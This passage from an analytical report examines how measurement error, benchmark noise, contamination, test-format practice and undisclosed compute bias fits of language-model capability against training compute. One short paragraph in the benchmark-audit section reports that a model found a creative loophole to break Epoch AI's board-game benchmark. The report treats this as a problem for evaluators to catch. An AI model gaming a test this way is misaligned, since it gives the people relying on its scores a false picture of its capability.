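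NIST's researchers also fitted a generalized linear mixed model to the results of 22 leading language models on GPQA Diamond and two other benchmarks. This method estimates the language models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. It gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but it relies on more assumptions about the data.

Generalized accuracy is the better measure for a compute–capability fit, since few people care about these 198 questions themselves. But the models on a chart usually all answer the same questions. If those questions happen to be easier than others of their kind, all the scores will be too high and the line will move up with little change in slope. Treating the models' intervals for generalized accuracy as independent would therefore exaggerate the uncertainty in the slope. The slope will be biased if the chosen questions favour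 larger or smaller models.

### Prompts, settings and scoring software

Two testers can give the same questions to the same model and report different scores. Epoch AI compared four popular software libraries for running benchmarks, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The libraries differed in their prompt wording and in temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. EleutherAI's library used a temperature of 0.0, OpenAI's simple-evals used 0.5, and the software for OpenAI's gpt-oss models defaulted to 1.0.

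One model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, depending on the configuration. If scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that six-point difference equals the effect of using 3.2 times as much compute. Some of the difference could be due to chance unless the researchers averaged many runs of each configuration. The differences were larger on tests such as SWE-bench Verified, in which a model works as an agent to fix real software. These tests need a scaffold, which is a program that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. A better scaffold can raise the score with no change to the model.

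Testing every model in the same way avoids part of the problem, although one prompt may suit some models better than others. Many scores come from the developers' own reports, and each developer can choose settings that favour its model. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may also select which results to publish. It supplements their figures with its own tests and with independent leaderboards, which also report unflattering results.

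Analysts often can't adjust for test conditions because papers don't fully report them. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored twelve well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight disclosed the cost of running the models or fully specified the software environment. Ghaderi did all the scoring alone in a single pass, so the averages are less reliable than the finding that all eight papers left out these details.

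### How many tokens a model may use

Modern agents can work on a task for hours, writing and reading millions of tokens. Testers have to set a limit, which affects the score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect by running leading models with progressively larger token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. On maths and academic questions, a budget of up to five million tokens improved performance by about 22%. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

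AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code. About 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity tests became solvable only with ten million tokens or more. In one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

A low token limit causes failures on the longest tasks first. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly as the human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore needed about five to ten times as many tokens.

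Newer models also benefited more from large token budgets. AISI measured each model's time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For models released over the past year, the trend in the best horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, enough to shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

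To the extent that newer models have more training compute, a low token limit will also flatten a compute–capability fit. Suppose the limit takes one point off the score of a model trained with 10^22 FLOP and two more points for each further tenfold increase, so that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP loses nine. A true slope of 12 points per tenfold increase then becomes 10. If testers instead raise the limit over the years and keep the old scores for old models, the slope will be too steep. The tokens used during a test also require compute, which the horizontal axis leaves out. A model with a high token limit can therefore look as if its developer had used training compute unusually well.

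### Four thousand models on one leaderboard

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, examined the scores of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. They divided the variation in scores among the benchmark, the contributor who submitted the model, the model's architecture and its deployment type, which includes how it was trained after pretraining. In a second analysis, they added the number of parameters and measured how much the slope of score against model size varied between these groups.

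| Source | Share of variation in scores | Share of variation in the size slope |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43% | 30% |
| Contributor | 9% | 17% |
| Architecture | 4% | 13% |
| Deployment type | 2% | 3% |
| Combinations of these | 27% | 37% |
| Unexplained | 15% | – |

The benchmark accounts for a large share of the variation in scores, mostly because some tests are harder than others. Comparing models on the same test removes this variation. Hardy and colleagues attribute the contributor's share to factors such as training data, compute and tuning methods, so much of it is a real difference between models. It counts as noise only when trying to isolate the effect of size or architecture.

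The size slope varied widely between groups. Hardy and colleagues gave it a reliability of 0.53, calculated as the squared average slope divided by the sum of that square and the variance of the slopes between groups. If the average slope were 10 points per tenfold increase in parameters, the slopes would have a standard deviation of about 9.4 points. This index measures how much the slope changes from one setting to another. Unlike the reliability ratio λ in the previous section, it can't be used to correct the slope by division.

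They then separated general ability, common to all six tests, from the abilities specific to each test. The size slope for general ability had a reliability of 0.97, on a similar but not identical index. Ability specific to the knowledge test MMLU-Pro also rose substantially with size, while ability specific to following instructions showed no clear gain and depended mainly on tuning. An analyst who used only MMLU-Pro would therefore find a stronger effect of size than one who used only the instruction test. This is a good reason to prefer a combined index for the vertical axis.

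Scores at the top of the ranking were particularly unreliable. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by general ability, only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. Studies that keep only record-setting models are likely to include some whose scores were too high, and the resulting error won't average to zero.

The study is limited as evidence about compute because it used parameter counts, which ignore how much text each model was trained on. All its scores came from one leaderboard, so it can't show how much scores vary between leaderboards. Many of the entries were also modified copies of a few base models, as in Mertens and colleagues' data.

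### The Bayesian capabilities index

Epoch AI changed how it calculates its Capabilities Index in November 2026 to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The index still uses the S-shaped curve from the first section, but it now uses a Bayesian method, which produces a probability distribution for each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines the published value as the mean of a model's distribution, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

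The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not a model's compute, release date or developer, so plotting the index against compute does not introduce the circularity that affects score-based compute estimates. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

Scores can miss the curve, and the amount of noise differs between benchmarks. If μ is the score that the curve predicts, the standard deviation of the actual score is:

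2 × σ_b × √(μ × (1 − μ))

Here σ_b is the noise of benchmark b when the predicted score is 50%. The data determine σ_b for each benchmark, so a noisy test has less influence on the index. The noise can include sampling error, differences in prompts, and a model's particular strengths and weaknesses, because all of these push scores off the curve. The intervals also allow for uncertainty about how hard each benchmark is.

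The noise term can't account for an error that raises all of a model's scores together. If a developer tuned a model for every test in the index, its scores would fit the curve well but at too high a capability, and the interval could be narrow. The intervals also don't cover the possibility that the S-curve has the wrong shape.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fix the scale, so their values have no uncertainty by definition, but random error in their results affects every other model's value. If the calculation overestimates the gap between them by 5%, fixing that gap at 20 points shrinks every other gap on the scale, and the slope of a compute–capability fit, by about 5%. An analyst who treats the published intervals as independent errors will miss this. It would be better to take many random draws of the whole set of values from the Bayesian model and fit a line to each, which would preserve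 the correlations between the models' errors.

### Ceilings and floors

Scores near a benchmark's ceiling are weak evidence about capability, and how weak depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, it needs about 35. Dividing the noise in a score by the steepness of the curve gives the approximate uncertainty in capability from one result:

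2 × σ_b / (α_b × √(μ × (1 − μ)))

Here α_b is the benchmark's slope, 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. The table assumes σ_b is 0.1 for both, a typical value under Epoch AI's starting assumptions.

| Expected score | Uncertainty from ARC-AGI (index points) | Uncertainty from WeirdML (index points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| 95% | 4.4 | 11.5 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 25 |

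Perfect scores also cause a technical problem, because the distribution that Epoch AI uses for the noise doesn't allow a score of exactly 0 or 1. Epoch changes these scores to 0.001 and 0.999. The choice of cut-off matters because, on ARC-AGI, a model would need to be about 33 index points above the benchmark's difficulty to have an expected score of 99.9%, but only 22 points above it for 99%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) raised this issue two weeks after the new method came out.

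Guessing sets a floor on multiple-choice test scores. If each of five models uses ten times the compute of the one before, and each tenfold increase adds 2 to the log-odds of knowing an answer, their expected scores on four-option questions could be 26%, 34%, 63%, 91% and 99%. A line fitted to the middle three rises about 29 points per tenfold increase, but the first and last increases add only about 8 points each. Compute would therefore appear to matter little in a sample of only weak models or only strong ones, although it has the same effect on underlying ability at every step.

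Subtracting the guessing score and converting the rest to log-odds straightens this relationship but makes extreme scores noisier. On a 198-question test without guessing, the standard error in log-odds is 0.14 at a score of 50% and 0.33 at 95%. A slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute in the middle of the scale equals 0.48 in log-odds. The 95% interval for compute inferred from one score is therefore a factor of 3.8 either way at a score of 50%, and 21 at 95%. A simple average of log-odds would give near-perfect scores too much influence, so the fit should give them less weight.

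Faulty questions can make the highest legitimate score on a test less than 100%. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that gave every correct answer would score about 95%. A score well above that would suggest that the model had been exposed to the answer key. Stanford AI Lab describes a method that flags questions with odd patterns of right and wrong answers across models, such as questions that strong models miss and weak models get right. A language model reviews the flagged questions, then human experts check them. Across nine popular benchmarks, up to 84% of the most strongly flagged questions were flawed.

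### Leaked questions and fresh ones

Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, which may include benchmark questions and their answers. A model that has memorised some of them will score higher without being more capable.

The most direct check for contamination is to write new questions that match the old ones in content and difficulty. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. The new set, called GSM1k, was written without help from language models. The researchers compared the two sets on the number of steps in the solutions, the size of the answers and how often people solved them. A model that does much better on the old problems than on the new ones has probably seen the old ones, or something very close to them.

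Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and in a few families the drop appeared at almost every size. The leading closed models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the original problems tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. Most models with large drops could still solve many of the new problems.

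This kind of test has sampling error too. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so for a model that scores 80% on both sets, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A drop of two or three points in a single model could easily be due to chance. A small difference in difficulty between the sets would also look like contamination, although it should affect all models in much the same way.

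### Preparation for the format of a test

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on questions similar to the benchmark's, without using any of the actual questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt called this "training on the test task" in a 2024 paper. They regarded practice in answering multiple-choice questions or working through arithmetic as legitimate training, but it makes models that have had different amounts of practice hard to compare.

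One study tested 56 base models (models that have had only pretraining) and compared those released before and after November 2023. At equal training compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on the knowledge test MMLU and about 17 points higher on GSM8K. After the researchers gave every model the same additional training on relevant examples, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

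A fit of scores to compute and release date would have attributed those 7 and 17 points to better training methods. That is right in the sense that the newer models were better at the tests. But most people use a benchmark as evidence of something broader, and with the extra practice the older models seem to have quickly learned what they lacked.

New questions in the same format won't reveal this effect, because a well-practised model will do well on them too. Researchers have to give all the models equal practice, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, or test the same ability in an unfamiliar format. Equal practice requires access to a model's weights or to a service for training it further, so outsiders often can't do this with the leading closed models.

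### Audits of the benchmarks

Epoch AI began publishing Benchmark Reviews in 2026. Stewart (2026) describes them in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, as audits meant to provide consistent information about benchmark quality. Readers can filter Epoch AI's list of benchmarks by whether the reviewers verified them, found them flawed or had too little information to decide. An analyst could drop the flawed benchmarks from a compute–capability fit and see whether the slope changes.

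According to the same newsletter, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch AI's own board-game benchmark. Such loopholes are a separate problem from leaked answers, and stronger models may be more likely to find them. If so, the error would grow with capability, and probably with compute. New test questions wouldn't help if they had the same loophole, so auditors also need to read records of how the models got their scores.

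### What contamination does to the line

The effect of contamination on the slope depends on which models' scores it raises most. The table below shows two ways contamination could add an average of four points to the scores of five invented models with a true slope of 12.

| Training compute (FLOP) | True score | Larger models memorise more | Smaller models tuned harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 30 | 30 | 38 |
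| 10^23 | 42 | 44 | 48 |
| 10^24 | 54 | 58 | 58 |
| 10^25 | 66 | 72 | 68 |
| 10^26 | 78 | 86 | 78 |
| **Slope per tenfold** | **12** | **14** | **10** |

The third column is plausible for leaked questions because larger models can memorise more of their training data and are usually trained on more text. The fourth might apply if developers of small models compete mainly on benchmark rankings. In all three cases the points lie exactly on a line, so the correlation is 1 and the chart shows no sign of error.

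A leak can flatten the line slightly even when every model memorises the same questions. Suppose each model has memorised a fraction c of the answers and would otherwise get a share p of the questions right. Its score becomes:

p + c × (1 − p)

If c is 10%, contamination raises a score of 30% to 37%, but a score of 78% only to 80.2%. Stronger models gain less because they would have answered most of the leaked questions correctly anyway. Contamination therefore multiplies the slope by 1 − c, reducing it from 12 to 10.8. It steepens the line only if larger models memorise enough extra answers to outweigh this effect.

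Contamination can also look like progress over time. Questions spread across the web after a benchmark comes out, so later models are more likely to have trained on them. Suppose two models were each trained with 10^24 FLOP and would score 54% on fresh questions. The first came out soon after the test and scores 54%, while the second came out two years later and scores 60%. If scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the second model appears to use compute 3.2 times as efficiently, a gain of about 1.8 times per year, even though there was no real improvement. If the analyst leaves release date out of the fit, some of this inflation goes into the compute slope.

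Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. These models are also the most likely to have published parameter and token counts, and hence accurate compute figures. Restricting a fit to models with well-documented compute could therefore reduce the error in compute but increase the error in scores. If the open-weight models are also the smaller ones in a mixed sample, their inflated scores will flatten the fitted line, as in the last column of the table. Fresh test questions, which are often easier to obtain than a company's compute figures, would remove the error from leaked answers but not the error from practice on similar questions.

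## What fits across released models show, and which models they omit

Researchers who fit test scores to training compute across released models agree that more compute goes with higher scores. But their slopes differ, and their samples contain almost none of the newest leading models.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) covers families of open models. A family is one developer's models in several sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) plots Epoch AI's compute estimates against scores on GPQA Diamond and on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest sample. The table compares these three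 fits with those of Ho and colleagues and of Mertens and colleagues.

| Fit | Models | Vertical axis | Source of compute figures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77, in 21 families | Combined score from several tests | 6 × N × D, where developers published both | Squared correlation above 0.9 within families |
| Denain | Those with an estimate | GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 | Epoch AI | 12 and 17 points per tenfold compute |
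| Ho and colleagues | Those with an estimate | Combined index from 38 benchmarks | Epoch AI | 0.51 index units per tenfold |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 | MMLU-Pro | 6 × N × D, with outside estimates for 16 models | 0.79 in log-odds per tenfold |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 7,000 | Six benchmarks separately | Estimates for the underlying base models | Top scores follow an S-curve in log compute |

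All five fits treat the compute figures as exact. None weights the models by Epoch AI's confidence grades or corrects the slope for measurement error, although Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 outside estimates.

The slopes are hard to compare because Mertens and colleagues measure scores in log-odds and Denain measures them in percentage points. Near a score of 50%, a gain of 0.79 in log-odds is about 20 percentage points, more than the 12 Denain found on GPQA Diamond. But Mertens and colleagues adjusted for release period and developer, whereas Denain's slopes include any improvement in methods that coincided with rising compute. Denain's 12 points also apply only above 10^24 FLOP. Below that level, most models scored close to chance, and some scored worse because they mishandled the question format. Denain's slope for MATH Level 5 was steeper than for GPQA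 Diamond, but with much more scatter.

GPT-5 scores 0.88 units higher than GPT-4o on Ho and colleagues' index. A slope of 0.51 units therefore means that a tenfold increase in compute goes with a little over half of that improvement.

### The best scores at each level of compute

Zhang and colleagues asked what score a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good later training. They estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, using this curve:

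score = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

Here y₀ is the lowest value of the curve, L is its total rise, and a and b set its position and steepness. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimated 98th percentile score is 56% on MMLU-Pro, 42% on GPQA and 54% on MATH Level 5.

To test whether the curves last, each one was fitted to the models of one period and checked against models from the following quarter. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, more than the intended 2% of new models beat the old curve. These tests show stability from one quarter to the next between mid-2024 and early 2025, too short a period to establish much about stability over several years. Accounting for compute also reduced the error less than one might expect. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-curve missed its intended percentage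 by 2.2 points, against 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

Errors in compute tend to raise an upper boundary like this one. A model whose compute is underestimated seems to score well for its compute, so it is more likely to appear among the top 2%. Suppose scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, real differences between models scatter scores with a standard deviation of seven points, and true compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Without compute errors, the 98th percentile in the middle of the range would be 14.4 points above the average. Classical errors of the Confident size raise it to 15.9, and errors of the Likely size raise it to 19.3. Most models in this study have published weights, so the smaller figure is probably closer. But as in Mertens and colleagues' data, one wrong compute estimate for a popular base model would misplace every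 model built on it.

### Why the fit is so close within families

Ruan and colleagues first reduced scores on several tests to a few combined measures. The most important of these accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models and worked much like an average of all the tests. They then fitted a separate line for each family f:

capability = θ_f × log C + ν_f

The slope θ_f and the intercept ν_f describe how efficiently the family turns compute into capability. The squared correlation was above 0.9 where a developer had trained all sizes in much the same way.

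Real differences in efficiency, as well as bad compute estimates, can widen the scatter across families. Within a family, the developer usually used the same data and methods for every size, which removes many of those differences. Some errors in compute are also hard to see within a family. If a developer trained every size on the same number of tokens and outsiders have that number wrong by a factor of three, every model in the family shifts by the same distance along the log-compute axis. The correlation is unchanged, and the error ends up in the intercept, where it looks like a difference in efficiency.

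Many families also have only three to five models. If scores were unrelated to compute, three models would still produce a rising line with a squared correlation above 0.9 about one time in ten. Chance can't explain such close fits in so many families, but a high correlation in any one family is weak evidence about the amount of scatter.

Slopes can vary a good deal even when the compute figures are accurate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, using four models per generation, and found gains of 0.41, 0.46 and 0.28 index units per tenfold increase in compute. Meta has published enough about these models to make large errors in compute unlikely. Ho and colleagues could not explain the lowest slope, which was for Llama 3.1. With so few models per line, a slightly unusual score for the smallest or largest model could account for it.

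### A frontier result that depends on one estimate

Mertens and colleagues concluded that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. In one calculation, they compared Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their sample, with GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. They attributed a gain of 2.9 to compute, partly offset by other factors.

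Their compute figure for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 (4.0 × 10^27) FLOP, came from the website LifeArchitect.ai. It is 62 times Epoch AI's listed figure and about 15 times the middle of the range that Epoch AI's hardware evidence implies. The next table shows the contribution of compute, recalculated with the same slope of 0.79.

| Compute for GPT-4.5 (FLOP) | Basis | Gain due to compute (log-odds) | Share of total gain |
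|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 × 10^27 | LifeArchitect.ai | 2.9 | 115% |
| 2.6 × 10^26 | Middle of hardware range | 2.0 | 78% |
| 6.4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's list | 1.5 | 59% |

Compute is the largest contributor in every row, but the growth in compute between the two models falls from the nearly 5,000-fold that Mertens and colleagues report to about 330-fold or 80-fold. In the original calculation, effects specific to the two models lowered the gain by 1.3, which made GPT-4.5 look unusually inefficient. This penalty shrinks to 0.4 with the hardware figure and disappears with Epoch AI's figure.

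The check without LifeArchitect.ai estimates uses DeepSeek V3 as the later model, but its compute figure of 10^25.8 FLOP is about 18 times too high. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10^25.8, with total parameters, but only 3.3 × 10^24 with active ones, so Mertens and colleagues seem to have used the total. Correcting this, again with the same slope, reduces the gain due to compute from 1.5 to 0.5. The whole gain from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3 is 1.8, so on this comparison most of the improvement came from something other than compute.

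The same mistake may affect their ranking of developers. DeepSeek ranked as the least efficient of the ten major companies, at 2.3 times the efficiency of small developers, compared with about 60 times for Microsoft and Nvidia. If they also counted total parameters for DeepSeek's other mixture-of-experts models, it should rank higher. Microsoft's figure may be too high because its Phi models were trained partly on synthetic text, and the formula leaves out the compute that other models used to generate it.

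### Models without a compute figure

Half of the models on Our World in Data's chart lack even an estimate of training compute, as Ritchie reported, and most of these are frontier models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) shows that the gaps closely follow company policy. In its selection of 62 systems up to August 2026, all 35 with open weights had a compute figure, while 19 of the 27 closed systems had none, including every closed release from 2026. Costa chose the systems for their relevance to forecasting, so these shares do not describe all AI models, but the difference between open and closed systems is too large to be an accident of selection.

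Scores can be missing as well. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Costa found these measurements for 26 of the systems, all closed, while most of the compute figures were for open ones. Only seven systems had both. If the correlation between compute and task length across those seven were 0.9, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.99.

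Omitting models from a fit does not always bias its slope. In an invented example, there are eight models, two at each of four levels of compute from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP. At each level, one model scores six points above a line with a slope of 10, and the other scores six points below it.

| Models left out | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| All four at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | 10.0 |
| Only the better model at 10^25 and at 10^26 | 7.7 |
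| Only the worse model at 10^25 and at 10^26 | 12.3 |

If companies withhold compute figures for all large models, the slope is still right for the smaller ones, but nobody can tell whether the line bends at higher compute. The slope becomes biased when disclosure depends on how well a model performed for its compute. A company with unusually efficient methods might keep its compute secret to avoid helping competitors, which would flatten the line. A company whose largest training run had disappointing results might do the same to avoid embarrassment, which would steepen it.

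OpenAI's o1, which Denain left out for lack of an estimate, is an example of the first kind. It scores 0.51 units above GPT-4o on Ho and colleagues' index, the same gain that their fitted line predicts from a tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI estimated that the extra training for OpenAI's early reasoning models took at most 30% of the compute used for the underlying model. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, then o1 belongs near the right-hand side of the chart and far above the line. Adding it would steepen the line and increase the scatter.

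Mertens and colleagues excluded o1 and nine other reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute such models use while answering. When they included these models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

Flattening seems the more likely bias at present. The missing models are mostly recent, and recent models tend to score higher than older ones with the same compute. Denain's examples are DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3. Anthropic gave an upper limit on training compute for most of its 2026 models, but plotting a model requires a specific value. Estimating the missing values from test scores would bring back the circularity that Epoch AI warns against.

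### How much of the scatter is error

Mertens and colleagues found large differences between models from the same company, even after accounting for compute, release period and developer. A model at the 90th percentile of this remaining variation got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th percentile. They call this variation model efficiency, but it would also include any errors in the compute estimates and scores.

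In a normal distribution, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so a factor of 41 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's Likely grade implies errors with a standard deviation of 0.61. Errors of that size in every compute figure could produce all of the leftover variation, even if the models did not differ in efficiency. But most of the models have published parameter and token counts, so their errors should be smaller. Errors at the Confident level would account for roughly a fifth of the variance.

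An error in a model's compute estimate shifts the model horizontally by the same distance whichever test is on the vertical axis. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, on a sample of almost the same size, the factor rose from 41 to 186, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.89. Even if all the variation on MMLU-Pro came from errors in compute, those errors would explain only about half of the variance on the maths test. The rest must come from the scores, perhaps because some developers concentrated on maths or trained on problems like those in the test.

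Sampling error can't explain much of it on MMLU-Pro. The test has about 12,000 questions, so for a model that scores 50% the standard error is less than half a percentage point, which corresponds to a difference of about 5% in compute. Differences in test conditions may matter more. Mertens and colleagues added 87 models from another leaderboard, where some scores came from the developers themselves.

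Zhang and colleagues found that base models with more pretraining compute quite often scored lower than those with less. The best scores after further training rose much more consistently with compute. Errors in the compute figures would disturb both patterns, so the contrast suggests that much of the disorder among base models is real, or at least comes from the scores. Some base models may be capable of answering but handle the question format badly until further training corrects this.

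Models can also be compared on pretraining loss, which does not depend on outsiders' compute estimates or on later reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared Anthropic's models on loss and on the company's own capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary in Japanese. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o3 likewise had roughly equal loss but scored 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

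Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 0.41 units higher than the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Ho and colleagues' index. Their fitted line across all models associates a gain of that size with about six times the compute. Equal loss does not prove equal compute, and the later model had more reinforcement learning, which also takes compute. Still, a company can clearly improve its models a great deal without improving their pretraining, and a chart with only pretraining compute on its horizontal axis will show that improvement as scatter.

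A more direct test would compare the scatter among models whose compute is known exactly with the scatter among models whose compute is estimated. Suppose the first group scatters by 7 points around the line and the second by 10, with a slope of 12 points. If the real differences are equally large in both groups, the extra scatter implies an error of about:

√(10² − 7²) / 12 = 0.60 orders of magnitude

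This is close to the Likely grade. The assumption is doubtful for comparisons of open and closed models, because the companies differ in methods as well as disclosure. Using models from one company that has published compute for only some of its releases would be safer.

### The dispute over progress in methods

Analysts use the same data to estimate how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. This rate affects how fast AI can advance. Ritchie points out that growth through compute depends on chip factories, data centres and electricity grids, which take time to build, while growth through know-how has far fewer limits.

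Ho and colleagues got very different answers from one dataset. They calculated how much the capability of leading models rose each year beyond what compute explained, then used the slope of capability against compute to convert this gain into equivalent compute. A flatter slope converts the same gain into more compute.

| Method | Fall in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|
| Slope from all models | 2.7 times |
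| Average slope from three Llama generations | 6 times |
| Slope from Llama 3.1 only | 20 times |
| Direct comparison of similarly capable models | 2 to 400 times, median about 10 |

The slope fitted to all models is probably too steep, because that fit leaves out the release date. Fitting the slope within a single model family avoids this problem but leaves very few models.

Using family slopes does not remove the effect of errors in compute, because calculating the yearly gain still requires compute figures for the leading models. If outsiders have the right figure at the start of a two-year comparison but overestimate compute threefold at the end, the total gain in efficiency will look a third of its true size, and a true rate of 6 times a year will appear as about 3.5 times.

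Direct comparison is even more sensitive because it selects models that match earlier ones with less compute than any before them, so it tends to pick out models whose compute has been underestimated. Ho and colleagues show how wrong the result can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the estimated compute. Projected over a year, that would be a gain of more than 200 million times (5^12).

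Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain between their first period, which ended in September 2023, and their last, which began in July 2024. This is about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of the periods. All of the gain came between the first and second of the three periods. Among the major developers alone, the gain was only 2.2-fold and was not statistically distinguishable from no gain.

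An earlier paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), used loss instead of benchmark scores. Whitfill sets out its model as follows:

L = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no amount of training can remove. N and D are the numbers of parameters and training examples, and q_N and q_D measure how efficiently the developer uses them. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data. The 2024 paper assumed that both efficiencies grow at a steady exponential rate, which means all developers have equally good methods at any given date.

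This assumption exposes the fit to the selection bias that Whitfill simulated. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes gains from the methods to the data and underestimates progress in methods. If they use less data, the fit overestimates that progress. The size of the bias depends on how much developers differ, so Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures from the simulations too seriously.

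Better methods could go with either larger or smaller training runs. A company with strong data engineering probably has both large datasets and good methods, but a company already ahead because of its methods may see no need to pay for a much larger run.

As evidence for the second case, Whitfill compares two estimates of β, the exponent for data. Controlled experiments, in which researchers trained their own models with fixed methods, gave about 0.37, while the 2024 paper's estimate from released models was about 0.04. Dividing by an exponent nine times too small would overstate progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first pass and notes that the estimates could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had themselves attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

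The ninefold correction looks too large. In Whitfill's simplified version of the model, which considers only data, the fitted exponent is:

fitted β = β × (1 + Cov(log D, ε) / s²)

Here ε is the deviation of a developer's log data efficiency from the norm for its date, and s² is the variance of log D among models of the same date. To turn 0.37 into 0.04, the ratio in brackets would have to be −0.89. A developer that used ten times as much data as its rivals would then typically be almost eight times less efficient with it. Classical error in dataset size is no more plausible as the only explanation, because its standard deviation would have to be nearly three times the true spread among models of the same date. A combination of these two explanations and a mismatch between the fitted equation and the real relationship seems more likely.

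Selection and measurement error are separate problems that can occur together. For a fit of capability to log compute and date, with classical errors of variance σ², the fitted slope is:

true slope × (s² + Cov(x, ε)) / (s² + σ²)

Now x is the logarithm of true compute, s² is the variance of x among models of the same date, and ε is a developer's advantage in methods, expressed as orders of magnitude of compute. The table shows the fitted slope as a multiple of the true slope, assuming standard deviations of 0.5 for x at a given date and 0.3 for ε.

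| Developers with better methods use | Exact compute figures | Confident-sized errors |
|---|---|---|
| More compute (correlation 0.5) | 1.30 | 0.97 |
| Neither more nor less | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Less compute (correlation −0.5) | 0.70 | 0.52 |

In the first row, the two biases nearly cancel, so the fitted slope is 0.97 times the true value. If companies published exact figures, the slope would rise to 1.30 times the true value and become less accurate.

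Correcting for selection requires a different kind of evidence. Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or an outside event that changes how much compute developers use without changing the quality of their methods. Such events may be hard to find. For example, a chip shortage that affected one company more than others would reduce its compute but also give its researchers a strong reason to look for more efficient methods.

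## What the uncertainty means for compute thresholds

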